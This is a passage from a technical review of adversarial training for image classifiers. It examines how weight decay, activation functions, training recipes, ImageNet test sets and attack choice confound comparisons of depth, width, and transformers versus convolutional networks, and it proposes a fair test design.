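The wider network gained more from the higher weight decay in all three rows, although the difference in the middle row is negligible. The relationship isn't simple, because with ordinary adversarial training at a weight decay of 0.0001, the wider network led by 1.15 points. Chance probably accounts for some of this variation.

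Batch size can reverse a comparison even between networks of very different sizes. With batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1, WRN-34-10 scored 3.02 points higher than an 18-layer network under ten-step PGD. With batches of 512 and the same learning rate, it scored 0.52 points lower, despite having four times as many parameters. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size put WRN-34-10 ahead again, by 2.13 points.

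### Settings that depend on the architecture

The strength of the robustness penalty is the clearest case, because wider networks need a stronger penalty. Wu and colleagues warn against the common practice of tuning the penalty on a small network and reusing it on wider ones, and they propose a method that automatically increases it with width.

The best learning-rate schedule may also depend on network size. For their final experiments with extra images, Gowal and colleagues chose the cosine schedule because it outperformed the stepped one on networks larger than WRN-28-10. But its advantage on WRN-70-16 was only 0.24 points, about as much as results vary between runs. That test also included weight averaging, which may have changed the schedule's effect.

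Activation functions interact with weight decay. Pang and colleagues found that a smooth activation helped an 18-layer network more than wide residual networks. Huang, Lu and colleagues then tuned weight decay separately for ReLU and three smooth activations. The smooth ones worked well only when weight decay was not applied to the scale and shift parameters of batch normalization, and the best amount of weight decay differed between activations. A study that changed only the activation could therefore reject a smooth one because the weight decay settings were unsuitable for it.

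The curvature of a smooth activation also affects robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) varied the maximum second derivative, which measures how sharply the activation's slope changes near zero. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked when this value was between 4 and 10. By their formula, it is 0.5 for standard SiLU and infinite at the corner of ReLU, so tests of SiLU against ReLU compare values on either side of the best range. Yu and colleagues found the same range for an 18-layer network and WRN-28-10, so this setting, at least, may not need tuning for every network shape.

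Squeeze-and-excitation, the attention block that strengthens or weakens whole channels, had opposite effects on robustness in two tests that differed in both data set and reduction ratio. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the standard block reduced robustness on CIFAR-10, while Peng and colleagues found that the block raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet by 2.05 points. Peng and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of the reduction ratio, which sets how far the block compresses its summary of the channels. The CIFAR-10 test used a ratio of 16, and theirs used 4.

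Peng and colleagues tried ratios from 2 to 64 in a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and found that robustness fell as the ratio rose. But adding the block was worse than leaving it out only at ratios above 32, so a ratio of 16 does not fully explain the earlier result. The training loss may have contributed, because Huang, Lu and colleagues used TRADES by default, while Peng and colleagues reported a gain from the block with ordinary adversarial training.

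The gain from applying Peng and colleagues' full redesign to WRN-28-10 depended on the training loss. It was 3.51 points with ordinary adversarial training, 0.51 with MART and 0.31 with TRADES. The measured benefit of the same architectural change can therefore be more than ten times as large with one loss as with another.

### Transformers and convolutional networks on ImageNet

Transformers and convolutional networks need very different training recipes, which complicates the debate over which is more robust. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier comparisons had set large Transformers against small convolutional networks and trained them differently. They compared ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) with the Transformer DeiT-S (about 22 million), and trained both for 100 epochs with a one-step attack at 4/255.

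Bai and colleagues could not use one training recipe for both ResNet-50 and the Transformer DeiT-S. The usual Transformer recipe combines AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, with heavy augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images. On ResNet-50, adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and was unstable with heavy augmentation. Even DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD with this recipe. Its accuracy rose to about 44% when Bai and colleagues introduced the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs.

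The usual convolutional recipe trained DeiT-S without collapse, but lowered its accuracy under 100-step PGD from 40.32% to 31.9%. ResNet-50 scored 32.26% with that recipe and ReLU, and 40.27% after Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, the smooth activation that DeiT-S uses. With GELU in both networks, ResNet-50 therefore leads by about eight points under the convolutional recipe but fails under the Transformer recipe.

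When ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were each trained with the optimizer and augmentation that suited them, and both used GELU, their accuracies under AutoAttack were almost identical, at 35.51% and 35.50%. This comparison is fairer than those in which both networks shared a recipe. It shows that ResNet-50 can match DeiT-S, but not that the two architecture families are equally robust in general, since neither recipe was fully tuned.

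In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that further changes to the recipe could reverse the order repeatedly. They compared ViT-S, another small Transformer, with ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design features from Transformers. Both had a modified input stage of small, overlapping convolutions and used similar compute (5.0 and 4.6 billion FLOPs, respectively). The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 as they added each change.

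| Training | ConvNeXt-T (%) | ViT-S (%) | Lead of ConvNeXt-T (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.6 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Initial weights from ordinary training | 42.2 | 44.3 | −2.1 |
| Heavy augmentation added | 47.5 | 44.0 | 3.5 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 1.4 |

Starting from a normally trained network helped ViT-S more than ConvNeXt-T, while heavy augmentation at first helped only ConvNeXt-T. The longer schedule then helped ViT-S more, probably because ViT-S needs more training to benefit from the augmentation. Researchers who stopped at the second row would have recommended the Transformer.

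The order of the changes also matters. Heavy augmentation improved ConvNeXt-T by 5.3 points when training started from ordinarily trained weights, but made training fail when it started from random weights. Testing each change separately would therefore have ruled out heavy augmentation, even though it was useful in the final recipe.

Changing only the training recipe raised ConvNeXt-T, with its original input stage, from 37.1% to 48.6%. The modified input stage added 0.9 points under the final recipe. The same pattern appears in larger networks. Singh and colleagues list two results for Swin-B, a Swin Transformer: 48.10% and 56.16%. The higher one comes from Liu and colleagues, whose ConvNeXt-B of almost the same size scores 55.82%. Much of the advantage Transformers had over older convolutional networks therefore disappears when they are compared with a modern one trained similarly.

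### The range of scores for ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is the usual baseline for depth and width on ImageNet, but its published robust accuracy varies widely. Bai and colleagues measured 26.41% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-50 trained with ReLU and a one-step attack. Singh and colleagues list 33.18% for an earlier ResNet-50 trained with three attack steps. Peng and colleagues reached 34.96% with ReLU and a multi-step attack.

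These networks have the same layers, yet their scores differ by up to 8.55 points. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 gained 4.82 points. A weaker baseline recipe alone can therefore make a new architecture appear to beat ResNet-50 by more than the gain from doubling ResNet-50's depth.

The activation function accounts for another large difference. GELU raised Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 9.10 points, slightly above the ReLU networks trained with more attack steps. Some of this gain may compensate for the weak training attack, in which case GELU would add less to a network trained with several attack steps.

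The table of published networks in Singh and colleagues' paper appears to show that depth is clearly better than width. ResNet-101 reaches 41.02%, while Wide-ResNet-50-2, a ResNet-50 with doubled internal width, reaches 38.12%. The deeper network also has fewer parameters (44.5 million against 68.9 million) and needs fewer FLOPs (7.9 billion against 11.4 billion).

But the two networks come from different studies. Replacing that ResNet-101 with the one trained by Peng and colleagues, at 39.78%, cuts the lead from 2.90 points to 1.66. Depth may still be the better choice, but more than a third of its apparent advantage depends on which ResNet-101 is used.

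### Differences in measurement

Architecture comparisons also depend on how researchers measure robustness. A standard attack such as AutoAttack, which *RobustBench* (2020) adopted for its leaderboard, makes scores comparable, but the models may still have been trained differently.

PGD is most misleading when the training recipe changes. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 against an attack that maximizes the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one, instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. Compared with the usual recipe, accuracy was 0.85 points higher under 40-step PGD but 2.01 points lower under their stronger suite of attacks. Pang and colleagues found a similar problem when they stopped the training attack early on some images. One version lost 0.36 points of accuracy under ten-step PGD but 2.47 under AutoAttack.

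PGD can therefore serve as a quick first filter for networks trained with the same recipe, but it is a poor tool for choosing the recipe. A study that tunes the recipe separately for each architecture needs a stronger attack during tuning as well as in the final evaluation.

The choice of checkpoint can also change the size of an effect, as it did for WRN-34-R with TRADES. Comparing last checkpoints mixes the robustness of a shape with how far each network's robustness has fallen since its peak. Weight decay affects when that decline begins, so the training recipe affects this comparison too.

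Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images inflates the reported accuracy, and the inflation can be larger for a network that fluctuates more during training. Choosing on separate validation images avoids this bias, but the choice is noisy if the set is small. With 1,024 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. Checkpoints of one network tend to fail on the same images, so comparisons between them are more precise than that, but differences of a few tenths of a point are still hard to detect.

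Papers differ in which ImageNet images they test on. Bai and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images, while Singh and colleagues used the 5,000 selected by RobustBench. Bai and colleagues' two networks tied on the full set, but on the smaller set, without any retraining, the Transformer scored 36.56% and the other network 35.54%.

Image resolution can also confound architecture comparisons. Singh and colleagues trained their networks on 224-pixel images and tested them at several sizes. At 224 pixels, ViT-S had a robust accuracy of 44.0%, and a convolutional network without downsampling between its blocks had 44.2%. When each was tested at its best resolution, the convolutional network led by 2.2 points.

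Many studies still train each network once. Yu and colleagues did so in 2026 and acknowledge that their results may vary between runs. Their main finding is less vulnerable to this variation than most, because it depends on the shape of a curve through many settings rather than on the difference between two networks' scores.

In Pang and colleagues' results with TRADES, a weight decay of 0.0005 and stored averages, WRN-34-20 led WRN-34-10 by 0.59 points at a perturbation limit of 8/255 (about 0.0314) but trailed it by 0.22 at a limit of 0.031. Such a small change in the limit is unlikely to reverse the true order, so random variation is the more plausible explanation.

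### The design of a fair test

A fair test of depth, width and stage proportions should change them separately. On CIFAR-10, it could compare a shallow, wide network such as WRN-28-10, a deep, narrow one such as WRN-82-5, and a version of each with a smaller last stage. Adjusting the width of the two modified versions to restore the original FLOPs would keep all four networks similar in compute. The comparison would show whether depth still helps once the last stage is small, and whether a small last stage still helps in a deep network.

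The test should cover at least three budgets, for example 5, 10 and 20 billion FLOPs, because a shape that works well at one size may not at another. Networks with a small last stage have fewer parameters than uniform ones at equal FLOPs, so the results should list both FLOPs and parameter counts. Interpolating between the uniform networks at the three budgets would also give an estimate of how the shapes compare at equal parameters. This would avoid the problem with WRN-34-R, which lost much of its lead when matched by FLOPs.

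Each shape then needs its own tuning. Weight decay and the robustness penalty are the most important settings to vary, given the results of Pang and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues. Three values of each give nine recipes. If the best recipe for a shape lies at the edge of the range, the range should be extended. Every shape should get the same number of attempts, since extra attempts give a shape more chances of a lucky score.

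The best score from tuning is likely to be inflated by chance. If runs vary as much as those of WRN-28-10, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, the best of nine equally good recipes would score about 0.36 points above their average. The final comparison should therefore use new runs with the chosen recipe, not the scores from tuning. Four runs per network would usually be enough to detect a true difference of half a point, but detecting a quarter of a point would take about fifteen.

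Twelve networks with nine tuning runs and four final runs each require 156 runs. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks for their 2020 study, and Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200. A well-equipped group could therefore run the test, although long training recipes with generated images would require much more computation. Tuning only the smallest networks would save computation, but it would bring back the error that Wu and colleagues describe.

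Researchers should select checkpoints using validation images and take the final scores from AutoAttack on the full test set. Liu and colleagues criticise benchmarks that measure robustness only at single points, so the test should also include several perturbation limits. The choice of limit could affect comparisons of depth and width. In *RobArch*, the deeper of two leading networks was slightly ahead at 4/255 but behind at 8/255.

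Architecture comparisons should report training computation as well as network size, because a small network trained for longer can use as much computation as a large one. For the same network, 100 epochs with three attack steps take about as much computation as 200 epochs with one. Some designers care mainly about the computation needed to run the finished network and others about the computation needed to train it, and the best depth and width may differ between these two goals.
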